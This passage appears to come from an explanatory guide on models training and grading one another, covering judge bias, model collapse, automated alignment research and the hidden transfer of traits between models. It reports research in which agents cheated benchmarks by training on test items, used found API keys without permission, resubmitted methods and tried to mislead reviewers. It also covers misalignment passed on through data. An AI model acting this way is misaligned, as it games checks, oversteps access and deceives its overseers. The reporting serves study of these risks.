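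The judges could hardly identify which answers came from their own students. But a small classifier could identify a student's teacher, out of the three, 82.4% of the time, so the students had evidently kept some of their teachers' habits. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias score between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. This suggests that judges often reward a familiar style without identifying its source.

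### Reducing the bias

The simplest protection is to choose a judge from a different family than the teacher. If that isn't possible, the lender can add unrelated judges. Suppose three judges compare evenly matched students. One has the 10% bias, the other two are fair, and all three decide independently. The related student then wins a majority vote 52.5% of the time, instead of the 55% it would win with the biased judge alone. But the lender can't always tell which judges are unrelated, because developers rarely disclose all their training data. Even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes, so a panel will still miss some errors.

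Checkable answers help more. If a program settles 80% of the comparisons and the biased judge settles only the other 20%, the student will appear to win 51% of the time. Li and colleagues also found the least bias on questions with one definite answer, such as mathematics, and more bias on writing. The lender could have a program check the figures in each letter and use the judge only for the wording.

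Some human labelling also makes it possible to measure the bias and correct for it. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with human ones and found that it wrongly preferred its own students more often than it wrongly preferred their rivals, by a gap of 17.8 points. Changing the judge's prompt didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

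### Agents that run another model's fine-tuning

*PostTrainBench* tests how well agents can fine-tune small base models. When it came out in March 2026, the best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, while the developers' tuned versions scored 51.1%. The untuned base models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so ten hours of training scored only about five points higher than a better prompt. A later comparison in *TrainExplorer* lists the Meta-Train system at 32.86%.

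Agents did much better when the job was narrow. One trained a small Google model to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google's version had to be good at many things, whereas the agent had only one test to pass.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a model that someone else had already tuned, or using API keys they had found to generate data without permission. The benchmark uses a language model to look for cheating and gives a cheating run the base model's score.

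A training run can also fail without anyone noticing even when the trainer is honest. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) describes runs in which the training error falls and every monitor looks normal, but the finished model is no better than the base model. The lender should therefore always include the base model in its final test.

Developers are now fine-tuning agents to train other models. *RSI-Prime* (2026) fine-tunes the large model GLM-5.3 to train smaller ones, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates practice tasks for such agents.

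### How AutoSFT searches for better training data

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSFT*, studied the choice of data by fixing everything else. Each round trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for three passes with the same script and a limit on training tokens. Every round started again from the base model, so only the new data could explain a lasting improvement.

The researchers list six things a data engineer can do: change the mix of categories, remove examples, repair them, replace their answers, write new ones, or change their order. A single agent running GPT-5.5 only changed the mix. It did so 33 times in 11.5 hours, and its best result came in round 9. Logs and other output filled its working memory so often that the system condensed it ten times.

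AutoSFT divides the work among several agents. An executor runs the training and tests, then returns a short report. Four analysts review the same round, one each for the data, the failed answers, the training signals and the history of earlier rounds, and each proposes one change. Another agent writes examples of skills that the data barely covers, and a meta agent decides what goes into the next round.

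With the executor, the system had to condense the main agent's memory only five times in the same period. Adding the analysts raised the best score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 60.6% to 67.1% over 30 rounds. In a separate comparison with a much larger token limit, adding the writing agent raised the best IFEval score from 78.15% to 81.58% and the best score on a harder test, IFBench, from 49.02% to 51.95%. On a programming test, the analysts added 3.7 points.

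New data improved only some skills. The model's success rate at repeating a prompt word for word rose from about 40% to 75.6% when the agent supplied examples. Its success rate on another task, which involved odd and even numbers of syllables, stayed at zero after three batches.

Each comparison used one search per system, so some of the gains may be luck. In the single-agent run, rounds 9 and 15 happened to use identical recipes, yet their scores differed by 1.5 points on IFEval and 2.5 on IFBench. The 2.9-point gain on IFBench is barely larger than the difference between those two rounds. The IFEval gain from the writing agent is more convincing, because every version from round 9 onwards beat the other system's best. A 20-round run at the larger token limit costs about $1,900 in model fees and uses about 130 GPU-hours, so a lender would want a clear gain before paying for one.

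### Automated researchers that correct alignment failures

Agents can also try to change how another model behaves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the broader task of reducing ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

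Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results on a forum. They couldn't train the model on a stronger model's output or on the benchmarks' questions. The program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

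For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This kept the agents from neglecting one benchmark to do well on the others.

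Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in simulated conversations they reduced the failures in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the 85% comes from the agents' best methods, while the 20% is the average of several people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. People also couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many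 noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a standard error of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26, an agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have shared blind spots with the agents. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on its score might hide its cheating better.

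In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. After Anthropic's full alignment training, the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the final score. The early version had also received some alignment training already.

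Chen and colleagues studied only failures that existing tests can measure. They didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody tested.

### What people still decide

In all these experiments, people set the goal, the budget and the test:

| Study | Goal | Budget | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Correct answers in a debate | 12,800 training problems per subject | Separate problems with known answers |
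| *PostTrainBench* | A higher score on one benchmark | 10 hours on one graphics processor | Questions kept out of training |
| He and colleagues | Target scores on chosen benchmarks | A token limit for each round | A fixed evaluation script |
| Chen and colleagues | Less of one alignment failure | 48 hours, with 30 minutes' training per method | A hidden benchmark and simulated conversations |

The form of the budget can change what an agent does. When He and colleagues gave an agent ten hours, it cut its training data from 264,000 examples to 69,000 to fit in more attempts. When they gave it a token limit and a target score instead, it kept using nearly all the data it could.

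People also kept the decision about what to release. The experiments produced research models, and Anthropic's released Opus 4.8 went through the company's own alignment training. Ding and Zhan's benchmark requires a person's approval. A lender that lets an agent tune its writer should also require a person's approval, after testing the chosen version on marked loans that the agent has never seen. If the agent tried many versions, the lender should also retrain the chosen one and test it again, in case it scored well by luck.

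Having models grade or run each other's training works only if people can recognise a bad result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The risk is greatest where success is hard to define. A lender can check whether a letter gives the right interest rate, but may learn only from customer complaints that a letter with correct figures was misleading.

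## Repeating mutual training over many rounds

Once the lender's models have improved by training on each other's output, they can write new data and train again. In this process, called recursive training, each round's data comes partly from models trained in the round before. It can spread useful skills through a group, but it also carries mistakes and omissions forward, and a loss too small to notice after one round can be serious after ten. The outcome depends heavily on how much of each round's data is real, meaning it comes from people or actual loans rather than a model.

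### Model collapse in a single model

In early studies, including a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, one model trained repeatedly on its own output. Such a model first loses rare content and then gets worse overall, a pattern known as model collapse.

Rare content disappears first because a sample can easily miss it. Suppose one in 100 of the lender's letters is about a payment holiday, and the writer generates 100 letters to train its next version. The chance that none of them mentions a payment holiday is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens and the lender has thrown away the older letters, the next version has no example to learn from, and the subject is unlikely to reappear in later rounds.

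Errors also add up. Suppose a model has to learn only one number, the average length of a letter, and chance variation in each batch of letters gives its estimate an error with variance $v$. If the model writes a new batch each round and trains on that batch alone, every round adds a new error to the earlier ones, and after $k$ rounds the variance is $kv$. If the developer instead keeps every earlier batch and adds the new one, the batch in round $k$ is only $1/k$ of the data. It adds a variance of $v/k^2$, for a total of

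$$v\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v.$$

After ten rounds, the variance is $10v$ if the developer replaces old data and $1.55v$ if the developer adds to it. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) cites later work claiming that the same limit holds for all models, although most of the early evidence came from small ones.

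Vu and colleagues consider full replacement unrealistic. Based on the published data sources of the Llama, GPT and Phi models, they think developers usually keep some old data, add newly collected text and train on a sample of limited size. The size limit stops the training set from growing every round. But if every batch is the same size and only the first is real, a random sample in the tenth round will be about a tenth real.

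### Two models that feed each other

Suppose two lenders each train a model to write letters, and a scale from 0 to 10 measures how detailed a letter is. The first lender's staff write letters that score 0, and the second's write letters that score 10. In each round, a share $a$ of the training data comes equally from both models, and the rest is the lender's own real letters. If the models' letters currently score $x$ and $y$ on average, their next scores are

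$$x' = (1-a)\cdot 0 + a\,\frac{x+y}{2}, \qquad y' = (1-a)\cdot 10 + a\,\frac{x+y}{2}.$$

The generated letters contribute the same amount to both scores, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves a gap of $10(1-a)$. If the models start at 0 and 10, their average stays at 5 and they settle at these scores:

| Generated share $a$ | First model | Second model | Gap | Rounds to halve a shared error |
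|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 | about 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Never |

The shrinking gap is an example of homogenisation, in which models become more alike in what they write or can do. The last column shows a separate danger, that shared errors can persist. If a bad batch moves both models up by one point, a share $a$ of that error remains in the next round, $a^2$ in the one after, and so on. At $a = 1$ the models agree with each other, but every chance error in a batch moves them both, and there are no real letters to correct it.

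Real data can keep models from drifting without keeping them different from each other. If both lenders trained on the same real letters that score 5, their models would stay near 5 at any $a$ below 1, with no gap between them. The lenders need to use different real data to keep their models distinct.

The gap also depends on whether the models train on their own output. If each model's generated data came only from the other model, the gap would settle at $10(1-a)/(1+a)$. At $a = 0.5$, that is 3.3 instead of 5. In this example, training on its own letters helps a model keep its style, though it can also preserve the model's mistakes.

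An average score doesn't measure how much a model's letters vary. A model trained on a mixture of short and detailed letters may learn to write both kinds, and would still score 5 on average. Two models' averages could therefore converge while each model's letters become more varied.

### Three models with different subjects

Vu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m, a small and now old language model from Facebook. One learned to answer questions in physics, chemistry and biology, another in school mathematics, and the third in school science. Over 15 rounds, each model continued training on a mixture of its own subject's questions, public books and text from all three models. In the middle setting, each round used 12,500 texts, of which half came from the models, a quarter from the model's own subject and a quarter from the books.

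The models got better at each other's subjects, although none of them saw another's real data. Vu and colleagues measured this by loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the correct answer. In one example, a model trained without generated data had a loss of about 3 on another model's subject, while that subject's specialist had a loss of about 2. After the models trained on each other's generated text, the first model's loss fell to about 2. When half the training data was generated, the models performed similarly on each task.

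Vu and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which each developer's data covers only part of what that developer needs to learn. A small or moderate share of generated data helped every developer, and helped more when their real data differed more. As the generated share approached 100%, the predicted error rose. This is roughly what one would expect if the models pass on both knowledge that the others lack and errors that only real data can correct.

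The language-model result is encouraging but limited. A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. Two of the three subjects were science, so those models learned from each other more easily than a loan solver and a letter writer might. Models with similar losses can also make different mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much they would still gain from voting. Later rounds drew real data only from the original collection, whereas a lender could add new loans every month.

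It's less clear whether the models people use are losing variety. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 language models on 155 topics covering 12 countries and found that the diversity of factual claims in their answers had increased substantially over three years. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. The increase over time is evidence against a general narrowing so far, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on other models' output. Better data or different training methods could have increased diversity even if recursive training was reducing it.

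### Who trains on whom

With three or more models, it also matters which ones learn from which. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. A stable source is either real data or a model that was trained once on real data and then frozen.

In their theory, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a loop of models that receives no data from a stable source. Suppose the lender's solver and critic train only on each other's text, while the writer gets 90% of its data from real letters and 10% from the solver. The solver and critic collapse because their loop has no stable source, and the writer collapses because it learns from the solver. If the lender added some real loans to the solver's data in every round,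 none of the three would collapse.

"Collapse" here means that a model's error grows without limit compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. The error may take a very long time to become large. In the letter-length example, suppose the solver's error variance grows by $v$ each round. The writer takes in a tenth of the solver's error, and so a hundredth of its variance. After 20 rounds, this adds only $0.2v$ to the writer's error variance. The lender should still fix the loop, since a little real data is enough, but it might not see any harm in the first few rounds.

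A small change in which models learn from each other can make a whole group collapse. Wu and colleagues describe a frozen teacher whose output reaches four other models, none of which collapses. If the teacher then starts learning only from one of its students, it is no longer a stable source, and all five models collapse, even though one of the students still receives real data. A lender that decides to update a fixed teacher should therefore also give it some real data. The proofs cover linear regression and a broader class of standard statistical methods, so they can guide the design of a group of language models but do not guarantee the result.

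A frozen partner helps only if it supplies suitable examples. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) studied a simplified text model that chooses captions and an image model that produces pictures for them. With the image model frozen, the text model still almost always ended up choosing a single caption. The frozen model only turned the text model's choices into pictures and never supplied an independent sample of captions.

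When Gao and Li let both models learn, each one's loss of variety sped up the other's. Pictures for common captions stayed varied for longer, while those for rare captions became uniform faster. Adding outside captions and pictures during training prevented this loss of variety. For the lender, new questions from customers would be the equivalent of outside captions. If the writer makes up all the questions, an accurate but fixed solver won't stop them from becoming repetitive.

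### When an error grows as it goes round

Even when every loop includes real data, there can be too little of it to control an error. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) assumes that a group of models has a settled state and gives a condition under which the group returns to it after a small disturbance, such as one bad batch of data.

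Each model $i$ gives its real data a weight of 1 and its generated data a weight of $\lambda_i$, so the generated share is $a_i = \lambda_i/(1+\lambda_i)$. Of that generated data, a fraction $w_{ij}$ comes from model $j$. The local amplification factor, $\beta_i$, limits how large a disturbance in the models that supply this data can become in model $i$ after retraining. In slightly simplified notation,

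$$\beta_i = \frac{\lambda_i M_i}{c_i + \lambda_i(c_i - g_i)}.$$

Here $c_i$ measures how strongly the real data constrains the model, and $M_i$ measures how strongly a change in the supplying models affects the model's training. The last term, $g_i$, accounts for the difference between the supplying models' output and the model's real data, and must be smaller than $c_i$.

In the simplest case, $M_i = c_i$ and $g_i = 0$, so the factor is $a_i$, as in the two lenders' models, where a share $a$ of any common error remained after each round. But if $M_i$ is twice $c_i$ and three quarters of the data is generated, the factor is $2 \times 0.75 = 1.5$. A disturbance can then grow as it passes through that model, even though a quarter of its data is real.

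Suppose one model has a factor of 1.5 and another has a factor of 0.5, and each takes all its generated data from the other. A disturbance of size 1 in the second model can cause one of 1.5 in the first, which then causes one of 0.75 in the second. Over two rounds the disturbance has shrunk by a quarter, and the average factor per round is

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.5} = \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87.$$

This average is the cycle gain, and it is below 1, so the pair is stable. If each model trained on its own generated data instead of the other's, the first would have a gain of 1.5, and the condition for stability would fail.

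In a network with several overlapping loops, a disturbance can grow even if every loop has a gain below 1. Suppose two models both have a factor of 1.2 and take half their generated data from themselves and half from each other. Every loop then has a gain of at most 0.6. But a disturbance that affects both models equally reaches each model through its own data and through the other's, so it grows by a factor of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 each round.

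The general condition deals with this by putting all the values $\beta_i w_{ij}$ into a matrix $D$. The group is stable if

$$\rho(D) < 1,$$

where $\rho(D)$, the spectral radius, is the factor by which repeated multiplication by $D$ makes a disturbance grow or shrink in the long run. For the pair with factors of 1.5 and 0.5 it equals the cycle gain, 0.87. A group that fails the test may still be stable, because the amplification factors are upper limits. A group that passes may still settle into a state where its models are all alike or all poor.

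Wei and colleagues ran tests on an artificial distribution with eight clusters and on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. In the picture tests, four image generators each trained on 10,000 pictures per round, some real and some generated. With every network they tried, picture quality fell as the share of generated pictures rose. The models generally became alike faster in networks with more connections. Loop length had no consistent effect, since shorter loops could slow the damage with the pictures but speed it up with the artificial data.

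When each generator trained only on its own output, the differences between generators didn't shrink. Wei and colleagues attribute this to instability rather than useful variety. A lender whose models start to differ more should therefore check that the models haven't gone wrong in different ways.

The picture experiments used one run of each set-up, and none of the tests used language models. Nobody can work out the amplification factors from a language model's weights, but the lender could estimate them roughly by changing a small part of one model's training text, retraining it, and measuring how much the other models' output changes in the next round. If the changes get larger as they spread, the lender needs more real data or fewer connections.

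### When one model writes most of the text

In practice, models don't all contribute the same amount of text. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a survey in which three companies received 88% of what American businesses spent on access to language models. If one supplier's text dominates the training data, other models might start to write like that supplier's models.

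Liu and Han tested this with eight openly available models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the models continued short prompts taken from human writing. The researchers put 2,100 of the resulting texts into a shared pool and fine-tuned every model on it, starting again from its original weights. In the standard version, each model wrote an equal share of the pool. In other versions, Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote 28%, 50% or 90% of it.

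With equal shares, the models' style changed greatly. The 20 most common function words, such as "the", "of" and "to", fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. Words got longer, and the models often produced chains of loosely related terms late in a text. The change then slowed, and the function-word rate was 74 after ten rounds. A check for repetition would have missed these changes, because at least 94% of each model's four-word sequences were distinct through the first five rounds.

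The loss of function words depended partly on how the text was generated. Liu and Han had used two common settings that make a model less likely to repeat a word, and function words are the words repeated most often. Without those settings, the models started at 302 function words per thousand, and the rate rose over the next four rounds. But the models also began to repeat themselves, and by the fourth round a filter was rejecting about half of their texts. A setting that modestly affects one answer can therefore have a large effect once the answers become training data.

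Liu and Han studied Phi-2's influence by using the equal-share models' average text in each round to trace a path. They then measured how far the other groups lagged behind on that path and how far they strayed from it. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the text, the group was 2.7 rounds behind in one run and 2.5 in another. This lag accounted for 72% and 64% of the difference that Phi-2 made, respectively, and straying from the path accounted for the rest. No share of the pool brought the other models closer to Phi-2's text than equal shares did.

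This is probably because Phi-2 changed slowly when it supplied most of the pool, so it kept giving the other models text from an early stage of the drift, which slowed their drift too. When one model supplied half the pool, Phi-2 put the group 0.75 and 1.3 rounds behind in its two runs, SmolLM2 had less effect, and Qwen3-1.7B didn't slow the group at all. Because the effect depends on the supplier, a lender can't assume that a dominant one will slow its models' drift.

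Adding human text reduced drift more reliably. Liu and Han took the version in which Phi-2 wrote half the pool and replaced part of the whole pool with newly drawn excerpts from books and web pages. Over five rounds, the models drifted 20% less when a quarter of the pool was human text and 42% less when half was, though still in much the same direction. Each version was run only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

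The models also restarted from their original weights each round, so one supplier's influence couldn't build up in the weights. In the experiments by Vu and colleagues, each model kept its weights from the previous round. A dominant supplier might steer the others more in that setup, but nobody has compared the two.

Whether the eight models converged depends on the measure used. Liu and Han used two encoders, which are models that turn a text into a list of numbers so that the distance between texts can be calculated. With one encoder, trained to compare meanings, the average distance between the models fell from 0.101 at the start to 0.021 after five rounds. With the other, it was about 0.008 both times. The distances aren't comparable between encoders, but the trends are, and only the first encoder shows strong convergence. A lender that relies on a single measure could easily draw the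 wrong conclusion.

### Dividing the data among more models

One possible remedy for models becoming too alike is to train more of them on separate data. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they shuffled the models' combined output and divided it among the models again. They did this for ten rounds with two model families, OPT and GPT-2.

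The models were scored by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, averaged over all the rounds so far. A single model did best over the first three rounds with OPT and the first two with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, a group of four did best. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little data, but it improved with time. With a larger version of OPT, a single model deteriorated more sharply, and the group of 16 did best over the ten rounds.

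Hodel and West found that replacing 10% of the generated text with real text each round helped the single model most, but it didn't remove the advantage of having several models and hardly changed the best number of them. Ten per cent is a small share, though. In the two-model example it leaves a gap of only one point, and Liu and Han needed a quarter or half real data to slow the drift substantially.

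Hodel and West suggest two reasons why several models do better in the long run. First, one model may still learn from text that is familiar to another. Second, if the generated data has become harmful, a model that trains on less of it is damaged less. The second reason would favour 16 small batches over one large one even if the models could learn nothing from each other. In further tests, Hodel and West found that neither the amount of data nor the number of models fully explained the result, so variety between the models probably contributes.

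These findings need not contradict those of Liu and Han. Concentration makes things worse in one study and slows the drift in the other, but the two studies concentrate different things. Hodel and West reduce the number of models, so each one trains on more of the data. Liu and Han always train eight models on the whole pool and change only who wrote it.

The best number of models for the lender depends on how many rounds it plans. If it plans two, dividing its loans among four solvers will probably reduce accuracy and leave too little time to recover it. Over ten rounds, the division could be worthwhile, especially if the solvers would otherwise all train on the same text. Separate training sets also helped preserve variety over five rounds of multiagent finetuning.

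### What to set and what to measure

The most important setting is the share of real data in each round. No study has found a safe minimum for language models in general. Using half real data worked in a small experiment by Vu and colleagues, and is a reasonable starting point. The lender should keep its original loans and letters, add new ones when it can, and give each specialist real data from its own field. It can check the real share using the record of sources it keeps for licensing. A developer who trains on web pages has much less control over that share. Liu and Han cite a survey of 900,000 new English pages in which a detector flagged 74.2% as containing some AI-generated text, though such detectors make mistakes.

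The lender also decides which models train on which others' output. It should map these connections before the first round and look for any loop that lacks both real data and a suitable frozen model. Removing a connection may help keep two specialists different, but it also stops one from learning from the other. If the critic's task requires knowledge of loans but not letter writing, there is little reason to train it on the writer's output.

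Each round can start from the base model or from the previous round's weights. Starting from the base model keeps earlier damage out of the weights, though damage can still return through the data. The lender should use the same text-generation settings throughout and test any change on a small scale. For instance, if it switches off a penalty for repeated words, it will have to watch for repetition.

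Before the first round, the lender should set aside real test questions that no model will train on. After every round, it should test each specialist on every subject and report rare cases separately. If 2% of the test loans have a payment holiday and the solver's accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, which could be mistaken for noise.

The lender should then compare the specialists with each other. Similar scores may be good news if a weak model has caught up, but if the models also give the same wrong answers more often, they will be less useful for checking each other. For letters, the lender can use two different encoders to compare the texts and measure simple features such as length, function words and repeated phrases. Someone should also read a sample, since a person may notice an odd new style before it shows up in any of the chosen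 measures.

Some changes will be due to chance, and running the same round twice with different random choices shows roughly how large these are. The lender should also train one version of each specialist on real data alone, for the same number of rounds. If this version does as well as the one that learned from other models, the exchange of text isn't adding anything.

Finally, the lender should save every model and dataset so that it can return to an earlier round. If the solver gets worse at payment holidays in round 4, the lender can go back to the round 3 models, add real examples of loans with payment holidays, and rerun round 4. If the problem comes back, the lender should stop at round 3.

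## Checking for traits passed on through training data

A student model can acquire habits from its teacher that nobody meant to pass on. Suppose the lender's solver tends to play down fees. It writes 5,000 correct solutions for loans that have no fees, and the lender trains the writer on them. Nothing in the solutions is misleading, but the writer could still start playing down fees in its letters. The risk depends on how the solver's own training changed it, how closely the two models are related, and how the lender trains the writer.

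### How narrow training can change a teacher

A specialist may have changed in ways its developer never tested. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later version of which appeared in *Nature*. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on programming answers containing security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On a selected set of open-ended questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

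Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. Plausibly, the model learns what sort of assistant would give such answers, and an assistant that supplies flawed code for a lesson isn't harmful.

The lender's solver was trained on correct figures, so it is more like the secure-code models, and these experiments give no reason to expect it to become harmful. The writer would be more worrying if it had been trained on letters that hid fees in the small print. Testing either model only on loans wouldn't rule out harm, because the surprising harm in these experiments appeared in answers about other subjects.

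### A love of owls in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from training data that has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* by telling a model that it loved owls and asking it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any answer containing anything other than numbers in a fixed format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked it about its favourite animal in many different ways.

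The student named owls much more often than the original model did. Training on thousands of number lists might by itself change a model's answers, so Cloud and colleagues also trained students on lists from the same model without the owl instruction. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the version in *Nature*, reports that with GPT-4.1, students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

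Numbers can carry a preference because the owl instruction slightly changes how likely the teacher is to write each one. If it raised the chance of one three-digit number from 0.10% to 0.15%, that number would appear about 150 times instead of 100 in 10,000 lists of ten numbers, which no reader would notice. Fine-tuning adjusts the student to fit many such differences at once. If the student started with the teacher's weights, an easy way to fit them may be to reproduce the internal change the instruction caused.

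Models seem to differ in how much the effect depends on the frequencies of the numbers and how much on their order. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in three versions of Pythia, a very small language model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, a larger one. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across answers from GPT-4.1 nano, most of the effect disappeared.

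Cloud and colleagues also trained a student on number lists from a misaligned teacher. The student learned to give harmful answers even though they had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another experiment, a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and they kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. The student trained on it became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This experiment is closer than the number lists to the lender's plan of training its writer on correct loan solutions.

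The researchers couldn't reliably find the traits by reading the data or by having language models classify it. Putting the examples in a model's prompt, instead of training it on them, didn't reveal the traits either. A filter that removes wrong or badly written solutions therefore probably wouldn't remove such a trait.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, one small training step on a teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $d$. Let $J$ describe how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. To first order, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by $Jd$. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction

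$$s = J^\top J d.$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

$$d^\top s = d^\top J^\top J d = |Jd|^2,$$

which is never negative. A positive inner product means that the two changes point in broadly the same direction.

For example, let $d = (3, 4)$ and $J = (1, 0)$, so the output depends only on the first weight. The teacher's output is then 3 higher than the student's. The student's step is $(3, 0)$, and its inner product with $d$ is 3 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 9. The student has copied the teacher's change in the first weight but not in the second. If the first weight also affects answers about owls, the student's answers will change too, even though it trained only on numbers. If the love of owls depends on the second weight, training on this data won't pass it on.

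The result has little bearing on long training. The sensitivities change as the weights change, so later steps may go in a different direction, and a student could eventually match the teacher's numbers without changing its favourite animal. Even if a student's weights have moved towards the teacher's, it may not have acquired a particular trait.

The proof also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher had exactly the student's weights and an extra instruction, so its $d$ was zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that in such cases the instruction shifts the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a certain direction, and the student learns to reproduce the shift. Traits that the researchers couldn't induce by adding the shift directly, such as a love of raccoons, didn't pass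 to students either.

The proof gives no guarantee when the teacher and student have different bases. If the student's sensitivity in the example were $(-1, 0)$, the same difference in output would produce a step of $(-3, 0)$ and an inner product of −9. The weights of two unrelated models also don't correspond, so moving one in the other's direction has no clear meaning. The steering-vector study found that the shifts depend partly on the model, and that they fitted another model's output less reliably than that of the model they came from.

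### Does it happen between different bases?

The first experiments suggested that a shared base model was necessary. Training on numbers generated by one GPT-4.1 nano model passed on its preferences to another GPT-4.1 nano model, but not to Qwen2.5. Transfer between different GPT models was unreliable, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think came from the same checkpoint. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the effect to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

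In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer unrelated everyday requests. They then trained a student with the same base model on those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5% after training on answers from the letter-counting Qwen, compared with 9.3% after training on answers from the original Qwen. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting, so it was capable of learning the skill.

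Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, did find strong transfer between model families. They told a teacher to favour a particular country, religion or politician while giving short answers to everyday requests, then removed answers that referred to the favourite. The preference passed on in nearly all combinations of two teachers and four students. In a further test with Google's Gemma 3 as the teacher, they asked students to name a favourite:

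| Student | Named Ronald Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

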